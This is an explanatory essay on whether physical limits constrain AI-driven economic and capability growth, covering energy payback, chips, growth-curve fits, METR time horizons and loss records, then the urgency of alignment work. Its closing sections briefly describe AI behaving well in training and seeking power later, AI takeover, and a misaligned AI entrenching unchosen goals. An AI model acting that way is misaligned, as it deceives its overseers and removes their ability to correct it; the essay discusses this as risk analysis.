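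growth rate ≤ 1 / energy payback time

doubling time ≥ 0.69 × energy payback time

For ten days, the shortest possible doubling time is about a week.

Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make their panels. If US power came entirely from solar farms, generating the energy used to supply everything the power industry buys would take 1.6 years, so the sector couldn't double in less than 13 months. It takes this long partly because manufacturers build panels to last about 25 years.

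For fast payback, Binder designed the system of thin, one-year perovskite panels that could run short of caesium and iodine. Iron-air batteries store energy for the night, and a power line carries it 1,000 kilometres. For each watt of average power, the system takes this much energy to build:

| Part | Megajoules per watt |
|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.57 |
| Batteries | 0.17 |
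| **Total** | **0.90** |

One watt is one joule per second, so the system generates the 0.9 million joules used to build it in 0.9 million seconds, or about 10.4 days. The panels alone would take less than two days. If making every material took only the minimum energy thermodynamics allows, the whole system would take 3.4 days.

Factories add to this. In a slowly growing economy, a factory can spread the energy that went into building it over decades of production. In a fast-growing one, most factories are new and haven't made much yet. For this design, the payback time in days is roughly:

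T = 10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. Since g can't exceed 1/T, the fastest possible growth is about 5.4% a day. At that rate T is 19 days, and the energy system doubles in 13. Delays in production raise this to 16 days. Other versions, with and without batteries or long power lines, double in between about ten days and a month, even if transport adds up to 12 days between each step of production.

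Some of the technology is unproven. Nobody makes this type of panel on a large scale, and tests of one of the battery's catalysts have lasted only hundreds of hours, but the catalyst would have to work for a year.

The estimate also covers only the energy sector. If technology otherwise stayed as it is today and human workers needed no equipment, Binder's economy would double in about seven months, and making energy free would only reduce this to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. For the whole economy to double every month, robots, vehicles and chips would need improvements as large as those in the solar design, and it's much harder to work out from basic physics whether such improvements are possible.

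### Three stages, and some rats

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its authors call a rough research note, divides the process into three stages.

| Stage | What does the physical work | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed labour | People following instructions from AI | A one-off increase in output, about tenfold |
| Robot factories | Robots that make more robots and factories | Doubling in about a year at first |
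| Nanotechnology | Machines built on a very small scale | Doubling in days or weeks |

The tenfold increase is based on the assumptions that AI makes workers twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers doubles as office workers who have lost their jobs move into manual work. The threefold gain for organisations looks high. In the data Binder uses for US manufacturing, a plant near the top of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and better management, technology and training account for only about a third of such gaps.

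Forethought estimates the doubling time of robot factories by comparing the value US manufacturers produce in a year with the value of their equipment and buildings. The equipment and buildings are worth about twice as much as a year's production, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Working day and night under better management could cut this to about one year. Elsewhere, the same note gives an estimate of "a few years". This is close to Binder's range, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because both use data on US factories.

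The figure for nanotechnology is based on how fast animals reproduce. Bacteria can double in hours, but Forethought thinks they may be too simple to build a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains, and their numbers can double in days in ideal conditions. Rats take about six weeks. These examples show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but a rat doesn't have to produce its own food or build the barn it lives in. An industrial system has to supply its own energy and materials, so Binder's payback calculation is a better guide to how fast it could grow.

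Robots should also get cheaper as factories make more of them. Based on other industries, Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. This corresponds to a k between 1 and 0.2 in the formula for hyperbolic growth. If it takes three doublings, k is 1/3, and each doubling takes 21% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, energy use could then increase 3,000-fold in about four and a half years, with the last doubling taking about a month.

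Forethought's own calculation gives a doubling time of a few hours. It starts with the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots that companies had made by 2025 and assumes a billionfold increase, to 10^14, which could run on 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But the world already has many mines, power stations and factories, so these would grow by much less. At 100 watts each, 10^14 robots would use about 10,000 terawatts, roughly 530 times the energy people use today. If costs across industry fell only in line with a 530-fold increase, the doubling time would shrink eightfold, from a year to about six weeks. Forethought acknowledges that other kinds of equipment could hold growth back in this way.

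### Chips

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip plant argues in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that AI would make surprisingly little difference to chip production. If AI did all office work at ten times human speed and could also use humanoid robots, the engineer estimates that capacity for advanced chips would grow by 17–18% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14%. At 18%, capacity would double in about four years.

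Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest chips. They cost about $300 million each, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for them. A new plant takes two to four years to build. After that, engineers typically need another year or two of trial production before enough of the chips work, because faults can come from interactions among thousands of steps. AI could analyse the faults much faster, but only after the plant has made the chips, and a single batch can take months.

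Binder, posting as djbinder on the forum LessWrong, answered a similar objection by saying that chips are a small part of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs. He added that if chip plants take a long time to build, the economy can build more of them at once. Another user wasn't convinced that money could make up for long lead times in such a complex industry, and thought that chips might become the bottleneck after a few doublings.

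The two estimates are partly about different things. The engineer forecasts the first few years, when Binder also expects slow growth in some industries. The engineer also expects little from robots because chip plants already run with few people. That is a good reason to doubt that robots would get much more out of existing plants, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly they could build new plants and printing machines.

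How fast an automated economy could grow depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker. Binder uses an estimate that 10^15 operations per second would match a human brain, but plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude. He agrees that growth could be much slower if AI needed a thousand times more computing power than he assumes, though he expects the cost of running AI to fall quickly. The need for chips seems to be the most serious physical objection to yearly doubling, at least for the first decade.

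### Demand and regulation

A reader of Binder's series asked who would be "buying a car every other day" in an economy that doubled every month. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Meeting that demand would take only about three and a half of the 11.6 doublings, so later growth would need another purpose, such as weapons, computing or settling space.

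Competition could give countries a reason to reinvest heavily. In Binder's example, two countries start out equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have about twice as much production after two years. Countries might still agree to limit growth, as they have sometimes limited weapons, but they'd have very little time to notice cheating.

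Regulation could delay an explosion by keeping the automated part of the economy small. In a simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, investors put a fixed share of GDP into factories that reproduce themselves. Total output doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, and still in only about 12 years if it is 0.1%, because most of the growth in factories comes from existing factories building new ones.

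This assumes governments would let the factories keep growing once they became important. Binder expects some government always would, but if advanced chips still depended on machines from a single company, a few governments could do a lot to prevent that growth. The chip bottleneck would then both slow growth directly and make regulation more effective.

### Possible or likely

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This seems right. The calculations assume full automation, so they can't show whether it will happen, or whether tasks that resist automation will hold growth back, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. They also give the fastest growth that production methods allow,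 but owners might not want to grow that fast.

Binder accepts part of this. He thinks economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen, and says they may be right. His figures are evidence against a different argument for slow growth, that factories can't reproduce themselves any faster.

An economy can grow far more slowly than its maximum possible rate. Binder calculates that the US economy of 1947 had a von Neumann growth rate more than twice today's, but it grew by only a few percent a year because its factories needed people to run them.

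## Whether a ceiling tells us when growth will turn

An economy can stay far below its maximum growth rate for decades, as the United States has done since 1947, so a forecast of AI takeoff needs a date as well as a speed. Growth has to stop somewhere, but that doesn't by itself mean a steep S-curve is coming soon.

### What the inference needs

Written out in full, the inference has five premises:

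1. The growing quantity has a largest possible size.
2. It therefore can't keep growing at its present rate forever.
3. Before growth slows down, it will speed up a great deal.
4. The speed-up will start within the next few decades.
5. Nothing else will stop growth before it gets near the ceiling.

Physics supports premise 1 for energy and computing, and premise 2 follows from it. Together they set a latest date for the end of present growth, but no earliest date. The curve is steep only if growth speeds up (premise 3), and the steep part comes soon only if the speed-up starts soon (premise 4). Premise 5 matters because growth can also stop for reasons other than physical limits.

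Karnofsky compares the world to a plane that is accelerating down a runway and will soon run out of room. By Karnofsky's own figures, the world would take 8,200 years to run out of room at its present growth rate. The historical trend and the prospect of AI that can do people's work are much better reasons than this limit to expect explosive growth this century.

A ceiling can still change a forecast indirectly. Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure that growth will stay at 2% forever, and gives a 20% chance each to an explosion and to stagnation this century. The limited number of atoms rules out 2% forever. If the forecaster moves the 60% to "2% for thousands of years, then a stop", the chance of an explosion this century is still 20%. If they split it equally between explosion and stagnation, the chance rises to 50%. The second change needs a separate reason to think that growth won't stay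 steady for thousands of years. Karnofsky's reason is that people who knew enough to approach the ceiling would probably get there quickly. That depends on how technology develops, not on where the ceiling is.

### A logistic curve with a distant ceiling

Suppose the economy follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10^70 times its present size. If it initially grows 2% a year, it reaches the inflection point after ln(10^70) / ln(1.02) ≈ 8,140 years. If it initially doubles every year, it gets there in about 233 years.

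| Early growth | Inflection point | Passes 10% of the ceiling | Passes 1% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | After 8,140 years | 111 years earlier | 232 years earlier |
| Doubling every year | After 233 years | 3.2 years earlier | 6.6 years earlier |
| Doubling every month | After 19 years | 3.2 months earlier | 6.6 months earlier |

At 1% of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 1%, from 2% a year to 1.98%. Nobody could see this in economic data, because world growth has ranged from slightly negative to about 7% a year. If a typical year is 1.5 percentage points away from the average, and each year is independent of the last, economists would need about 22,500 years of data to detect a change of 0.02 points, which is more than twice as long as the whole climb to the inflection point.

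Better measurements wouldn't help much. Even if economists knew that growth was at 99% of its early rate, give or take one percentage point, the ceiling could be anywhere from 50 times the economy's present size to infinity.

However fast the economy grows, the slowdown becomes obvious only in the last few doublings before the inflection point. That would give people about a century of warning at 2% growth, but only about three months if the economy doubled every month. Steady growth today is therefore weak evidence that the ceiling is far away, and in a fast explosion, a nearby ceiling would hardly show until the explosion was nearly over.

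### The argument from duration

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to estimate how long something will last without knowing what might end it. If the present is a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 50% chance that we are in the middle half of that lifetime. The time left is then between a third of its present age and three times its age. More generally, for something that has lasted A years:

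chance of lasting at least Y more years = A / (A + Y)

Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The rule gave a 50% chance that the wall would last between 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

If modern growth began around 1800, it is 226 years old. The rule gives it an 18% chance of ending in the next 50 years and a 2.7% chance of lasting another 8,200, which is much more pessimistic than the argument from atoms. Both probabilities depend heavily on when modern growth began.

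| Start of the era | Age in years | Chance that it ends within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 76 | 40% |
| 1800 | 226 | 18% |
| 10,000 BCE | about 12,000 | 0.4% |

The result also depends on whether we count years or output. The table treats the present as a random year of the era, but we could instead treat it as a random unit of the era's total output. If output has grown by 2% a year since 1800 and continues to, the world will produce as much in the next 35 years as it has since 1800. The rule would then give a 50% chance that the era ends within 35 years, compared with 13% if we count years. There's no obvious reason to prefer either method.

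The rule is reasonable only for someone who knows almost nothing except how long something has lasted. Applied to a healthy 90-year-old, it gives an even chance of reaching 180. We know a lot about what makes economies grow, and that knowledge should count for more than the age of the trend. Even if the rule is right, the trend could end with growth fading, collapsing or exploding, so the rule doesn't support premise 3.

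### When growth accelerates, the ceiling hardly affects the date

If growth is hyperbolic, the curve itself determines when growth turns. This table shows how many years each curve takes to reach its fastest absolute growth, starting from a value of 1 with 2% growth.

| Curve | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10^70 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 232 | 8,140 |
| Hyperbola with a ceiling, k = 1/2 | 96 | 100 |
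| Hyperbola with a ceiling, k = 1 | 52 | 50 |

Raising the ceiling by 68 orders of magnitude delays the turn by almost 8,000 years on the logistic curve, but by at most four years on either hyperbola. With k = 1, the turn comes slightly sooner, because the higher ceiling slows growth less before the turn.

If the economy were already on a hyperbola, premises 3 and 4 would both be true, and forecasters could work out the date without knowing where the ceiling was. They would need k, the present growth rate, and some reason to think the curve would continue. Several people have tried to get all three from historical data.

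### What happened to the 1960 forecast

Von Foerster and colleagues' formula has the population rising from about three billion in 1958 to infinity in 2026. They thought their forecast was fairly safe because they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last data point, but that figure is the roughly 4% increase in the calendar year from 1958 to 2026, not the increase in population.

They also calculated that, with the same curve and the population data of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

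The forecast date, 13 November 2026, has passed. The forecast's error range extends to mid-2032, but even if we move the date that far and change nothing else, the formula gives 33 billion people for November 2026, about four times the actual number.

It's hard to say when the forecast failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the start of the divergence to the 1960s, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) describes it as evident since the late 1970s. MacEachern gave the date as 1993.

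Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the growth rate from population size. Under the formula, population growth should have passed 2.1% a year around 1980 and kept rising. Actual growth had peaked at 2.1% in 1968, so by 1980 it was below the curve. But the world's population was still above the curve, at about 4.4 billion compared with the formula's 4.0 billion, because it had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s. The curve didn't catch up until the mid-1990s. For about 15 years after growth fell below the curve, anyone who looked only at population size would have thought the forecast was doing well.

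Falling birth rates caused the break long before anyone could be "squeezed to death", as the 1960 paper put it. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and thinks its larger point was that a self-regulating system can't be predicted from past data. If Rocha is right, the forecast's failure supports von Foerster's view of such systems, but not the equation.

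More recent data haven't settled the shape of the curve. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) refitted it with population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The curve that fits the earlier data wouldn't reach infinity until 3130. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about Charlemagne, and it suggests the apparent success of early forecasts depended on which population estimates people used.

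Yakovenko dates the end of hyperbolic growth to 2000. But his fitted hyperbola gives 8.5 billion people for that year, when about 6.1 billion were alive, so the population must have fallen below this curve, too, before then.

Yakovenko adds a term to keep the modelled population from becoming infinite, which makes it peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion and then fall in a mirror image of its rise. The United Nations' count is already slightly above that peak, though Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run a little lower. The UN's 2024 projections show the population rising until the 2080s. A curve with a built-in turning point can therefore be as misleading as one without.

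The blog post *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* instead adds an ordinary ceiling to the 1960 equation and finds that several choices of parameters fit the data reasonably well. The data still don't determine a single ceiling, decades after growth began to slow.

### Growth modes and Roodman's curve

Economic output seems to have accelerated in a similar way. *A Compact Mathematical Model* finds that from year 1 to 1973, world output rose in proportion to 1/(time left)², where the time left is the number of years until the curve reaches infinity. This corresponds to a k of one half.

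Roodman's 2020 fit, which covers 12,000 years and allows for random shocks, gives a k of about 0.55 and a median date of 2047 for the economy to reach infinity. At that k, an economy due to reach infinity in 2047 should have been growing by about 1 / (0.55 × 28) = 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth averaged about 3.7% over the previous two decades.

If the economy instead started accelerating from the 3.1% growth forecast for 2026, the formula would reach infinity around 2085 with the same k. Using the actual growth rate delays the date by nearly 40 years, while a different ceiling would move it by only a few years. Growth has mostly slowed since the 1960s, and the formula doesn't guarantee that it will accelerate again.

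Hanson had fitted a different kind of curve in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). Instead of one smooth acceleration, he described three periods of steady growth:

| Growth mode | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between nine and 16 days. Output grew a few hundredfold during each earlier mode of growth before the next began, which Hanson took as a weak sign that a new mode could start within the next century.

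"Weak" is the right word because the pattern contains only two jumps. The timing also comes from counting past doublings, not from any physical limit on hunting or farming.

If growth normally accelerates smoothly, as in Roodman's curve, the slowdown since the 1960s is evidence that the acceleration has ended. If it instead accelerates in jumps, as in Hanson's, we'd expect steady growth between them, and there might be little warning before the next one. Yakovenko's finding that population growth switched to a faster curve around 1700 fits somewhat better with jumps.

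We probably can't tell from the data which of them is right. In a 2020 review of the evidence, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that estimates of output and population for most of history are too rough to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate changes. Roodman's data rely on such estimates for most of the 12,000 years they cover. Karnofsky also acknowledges an open debate about whether Roodman fitted the right sort of curve.

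Both fits are still useful against the assumption that growth has always been steady. They somewhat support premise 3, that growth could speed up again, because growth has sped up before. They support premise 4 much less, since their dates depend on a trend that stopped about 60 years ago or on a sample of two.

### S-curves fitted to AI task lengths

AI capability has a much shorter history than the economy, but researchers have measured it more carefully. METR's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of four hours and 50 minutes, according to the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

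METR originally found that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data on 15 leading models and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which would mean progress had already begun to level off. But the forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that in METR's updated analysis, recent time horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing tenfold a year. Progress across models from much the same period therefore seemed to be slowing in one analysis and speeding up in the other.

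The difference comes largely from how each side measured errors. Ge and his coauthors measured them in minutes, which gave their S-curve a typical error of about five minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But nearly all of the error in minutes comes from the latest models. If a curve is 20% too low for a model with a time horizon of 160 minutes, it is off by 32 minutes. If it is ten times too high for an early model with a time horizon of six seconds, it is off by less than a minute. METR fitted the logarithms of the time horizons, which gives a tenfold error the same weight for any model. Ge and his coauthors acknowledge that the comparison isn't rigorous and that data alone can't rule out either curve.

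The S-curve failed almost immediately. METR had estimated time horizons of about an hour and a half for o3, released in April 2025, and an hour and 50 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so a curve with its inflection point between those two models should level off at a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't in the data, was already well past that. METR's estimate for it is very uncertain because METR had few tasks that long, but time horizons kept rising with later models.

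Ge and colleagues also fit a model in which capability is the product of two S-curves. One is for base models, which learn to predict text, and the other is for reasoning, the later training that teaches models to work through problems. The second curve rises as the first levels off, so their product looks exponential for a while. They estimated that the inflection points were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

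Ge and colleagues prove that this works for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. Growth continues until the last curve turns, though its percentage rate falls as the earlier ones level off. When growth plateaus therefore depends on how many breakthroughs are still to come. We can't get that number from past data, and they leave the question to people who know the technology.

Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so data from the second half of the year should have shown which was more accurate. But METR's chart ended in May with Claude Mythos. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. Their report is evidence against the predicted plateau, but it doesn't extend METR's curve.

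A test can also create a plateau, because once models can do nearly every task in it, their scores stop rising even if the models keep improving. The time horizons in METR's chart depend on which tasks METR chose. That limits the comparison some people make with the Keeling Curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, where a given concentration means the same thing every year.

Signs of acceleration need the same care. On the one measure where Epoch AI found no acceleration, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training may not have focused on those conditions.

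The forum user nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and both were fairly steady before and after. Anthropic may have started large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI. If so, people who see two accelerations in a row may be counting the same one-off improvement twice. A one-off improvement followed by steady progress is neither hyperbolic growth nor the start of a plateau.

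### What OpenAI's loss record shows

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because the measure hasn't changed. According to Cotra and Denain, it covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of code from OpenAI's codebase.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over every token (a word or part of a word) in the test. A model that gave each correct token a probability of about 50% would have a loss of 0.7.

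Before 2026, the typical probability rose by about 2% a year. Since then, loss has fallen by 0.156 a year, which raises the typical probability by about 17% a year.

Loss is close to its limit. It can't fall below zero, which would mean predicting every token with certainty. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, it would fall from 0.7 to zero in four and a half years. The true limit must be higher than zero, because nobody could predict every name and comment in a program, so the decline has to slow before then. This is a rare case in which we can use a ceiling to predict something about the next few years.

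Knowing the limit on loss is little help in predicting when AI capability will level off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over that time, models went from doing tasks of a few minutes to doing tasks of several hours, mostly because of reasoning and other training after pretraining. Small improvements in loss near the limit could also turn out to matter a lot. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they'll be.

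The record is a good test of the claim that base models had levelled off. That claim fairly described OpenAI's models in the years up to early 2026. But Cotra and Denain found that the trend broke upward in February 2026, the same month Ge and colleagues published their paper. Raschka takes the record as confirmation that pretraining isn't plateauing.

However, it would be a mistake to extend the new line very far, because it rests on a few models released within months of each other, and the steep fall may have come partly from delayed research and unused chips, as gw suggested. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training computation. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

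Some of the kink could also come from measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, which raises the loss per token. At a loss of around 0.8, tokens 5% longer would add about 0.04, enough to hide nearly two years of progress at the earlier pace. Progress before 2026 would then look slower than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord also suggested that the shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

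Curves from different companies are even harder to compare. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's loss record, which also falls over time. But Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). An Anthropic model could therefore have a lower loss per token than an OpenAI model without predicting text any better.

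Other measures of capability haven't sped up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but in most tests a model can write many tokens before it answers, and models may differ in how well they use those tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

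People could also flatten the loss curve on purpose. Pachocki proposes that AI companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. If they did, loss might level off well above any mathematical minimum. Capability could still rise if companies got more out of reinforcement learning, and Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would give them a reason to do so.

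## What this means for how urgent alignment work is

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies stop at agreed limits until they can monitor their models better, so he evidently doesn't think they can do this well enough yet. In the same month, Kinniment and colleagues reported that it's getting harder to test how much the best public models could contribute to AI research. Companies and testers already have these problems while AI is still very far below any physical limit.

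The urgency of alignment work depends on four questions, and physical limits help much more with some of them than with others.

| Question | Limits that matter most | What a more distant ceiling changes |
|---|---|---|
| When could AI first do irreversible harm? | Present abilities and safeguards | Almost nothing |
| How fast would it go from there to far greater ability? | Chips, experiments, and how quickly research gets harder | Little if growth accelerates, a lot if it doesn't |
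| How far above human ability could it get? | Energy, heat and the best possible algorithms | The answer itself |
| Would the arrangements at the plateau last? | The speed of light, and whether discoveries have run out | Mainly when the plateau comes |

### Danger far below the ceiling

Suppose AI becomes able to do irreversible harm once effective compute has grown another thousandfold. That point is a quarter of the way to a ceiling 12 orders of magnitude above today's level, and an eighth of the way to a ceiling 24 orders of magnitude above it. AI reaches that point on the same day in either case.

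A physical limit on AI capabilities could prevent the danger only if it were below the level at which AI becomes dangerous. That's unlikely, because people can already do irreversible harm, and in *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century* Karnofsky calls human brains an "existence proof" that a physical object can do what scientists do. People could also run many copies of software that matched one scientist.

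Slow economic growth isn't much protection either. Forethought estimates that nuclear weapons increased the destructive power of the world's explosives ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. The world economy grew only about eightfold from 1931 to 1980, according to estimates the Center on Long-Term Risk uses. In a year when forecasters expected world growth of about 3%, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities.

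AI might not need to match the best humans to be dangerous. According to Forethought's paper, people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or a company, and this risk is likely to come before the risk of AI taking over by itself. It's easier to take power with the help of people who already have some. Aligning AI with its user's intentions wouldn't prevent this, since a would-be dictator's robot army is dangerous precisely because it obeys. The paper therefore recommends limiting how concentrated power can become, as well as solving alignment.

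Vinding's case that growth is fading is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeoff. Someone who accepts it might reasonably spread their effort across more problems, instead of preparing mainly for one short period of upheaval. But his case is a much weaker reason to think AI will stay safe. If an AI system could help someone design a pathogen, it would be dangerous even in an economy growing by only 1% a year.

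### A century of decisions in ten years

In their paper for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write that AI will more likely than not compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. In their simplest model, this requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year.

They illustrate the problem by imagining that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. The Manhattan Project would have started three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

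If everything sped up equally, history would follow the same course in less time. But faster research doesn't make people think faster or shorten a term of office. The paper compares the result to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Some decisions can still wait. There's little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it much better, and MacAskill and Moorhouse would mostly leave nanotechnology until later. They worry more about opportunities that disappear. Before anyone knows whether the United States or China will lead in AI, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one has won, it has little reason to share.

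Alignment is especially hard to leave to later AI, because people would first have to trust the AI that did the work. They might be able to check its results or use weaker systems that they understand better, so some of the work could wait. But the paper describes no widely accepted solution as of March 2025, and Pachocki's proposal suggests that companies still didn't have one 20 months later.

### A five-year research programme

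How much an early start helps depends on how long takeoff lasts. Suppose an alignment research programme takes five years and produces nothing useful until it finishes. The table shows how much of the takeoff remains when the results arrive.

| Start of the programme | One-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff | Hundred-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| When takeoff begins | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| 2 years earlier | 0% | 70% | 97% |
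| 4 years earlier | 0% | 90% | 99% |
| 4½ years earlier | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 5 years earlier | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose an alignment research programme takes five years. If takeoff lasts one year, a team that starts when takeoff begins will finish four years after it ends. A team that starts four years before takeoff will finish only as it ends, while one that starts five years before will have results for the whole takeoff. If takeoff lasts ten years, a team that starts when it begins will have no results until halfway through. If software improves steadily by 12 orders of magnitude over those ten years, AI will be a million times more efficient by the time the team finishes. If the same improvement is spread over a hundred years, AI will be only about four times more efficient by then.

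The team doesn't know when takeoff will begin, so it can't simply start five years early. Suppose takeoff is equally likely to begin at any time in the next 20 years. Postponing the programme by a year then reduces the share of takeoff that the results can be expected to cover by:

- 5 percentage points for a one-year takeoff
- about 2.8 points for a ten-year takeoff
- about 0.3 points for a hundred-year takeoff

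Delaying alignment work does nearly twice as much harm if takeoff lasts one year instead of ten, but ten times as much if it lasts ten years instead of a hundred. People who disagree about whether takeoff will last one year or ten should still mostly agree that the work is worth starting now.

These percentages give every part of a takeoff equal weight. If AI can do irreversible harm from the start, the first few years matter more than the table suggests, even in a takeoff that lasts a century. The extra time in a slow takeoff only helps people correct mistakes that they survive.

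AI could also help a team that starts late. Suppose AI can do four of the five years of work ten times as fast, but can't speed up the remaining year, which goes to things like long experiments and negotiations. If the team starts when takeoff begins, the programme takes 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 years, which is still too long for a one-year takeoff. If the team does the slow year beforehand, the rest takes about five months, and when it finishes, 60% of the takeoff will remain.

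In this example, one year of the right preparation is worth more than four years of a head start without AI's help. This supports Forethought's emphasis on time lags. New institutions and treaties can take years to set up, and officials need time to learn enough to make good decisions. But the calculation assumes that people can trust AI's work as soon as takeoff begins, and that they notice when it begins. The paper suggests agreeing in advance on a clear signal, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers.

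### A higher ceiling makes alignment harder

Developers have relied on people to notice when a model behaves badly and to train it not to. Researchers at Forethought expect this approach to work less well as AI does more things that people can't understand. A system with bad goals could also behave well during training and try to gain power later.

If AI levelled off near the ability of a very good human expert, other experts could still check much of its work. But if it can become far more capable than any person, developers need alignment methods that work even when nobody can check its answers directly. A high limit on AI capability is a reason to work on these harder versions of the alignment problem, but it doesn't mean that AI will become dangerous sooner.

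The height of the ceiling could affect the best order in which to develop AI. Forethought suggests that speeding up algorithmic progress now could make a later intelligence explosion less extreme, because software would have less room left to improve.

The model of software progress used earlier gives a rough idea of how much this might help. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the last of 40 doublings takes about two days. If developers use up four of the 12 orders of magnitude before the explosion begins, about 27 doublings remain, and the last one takes about nine days.

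Nine days is still far too short for a government to respond, and faster progress now would bring dangerous AI sooner, so the trade looks bad on these numbers. It could be worthwhile if developers first used up nearly all the room for improvement, but by then they'd already have extremely capable AI.

### Why early choices might last

Physical limits could make early choices more important if the arrangements in place when growth stops are very hard to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call this lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) summarises. They define a feature of society as locked in when people could no longer be very uncertain about how it will turn out in the long run. Society can still change after this, but the range of likely outcomes is much narrower.

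One way to do this would be to have AI enforce a constitution:

1. The country's leaders train an AI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AI's goal.
2. They give the AI enough control over the army and police to stop anyone from breaking the constitution or building a rival force.
3. They store copies of the AI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. From time to time, they run one of the original copies to check that the AI in charge hasn't drifted from its goals.

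This works as intended only if someone has solved alignment. Otherwise, the AI might use the same methods to preserve goals that nobody chose. Solving alignment would remove that danger but also make deliberate lock-in easier, so it matters a great deal who writes the constitution.

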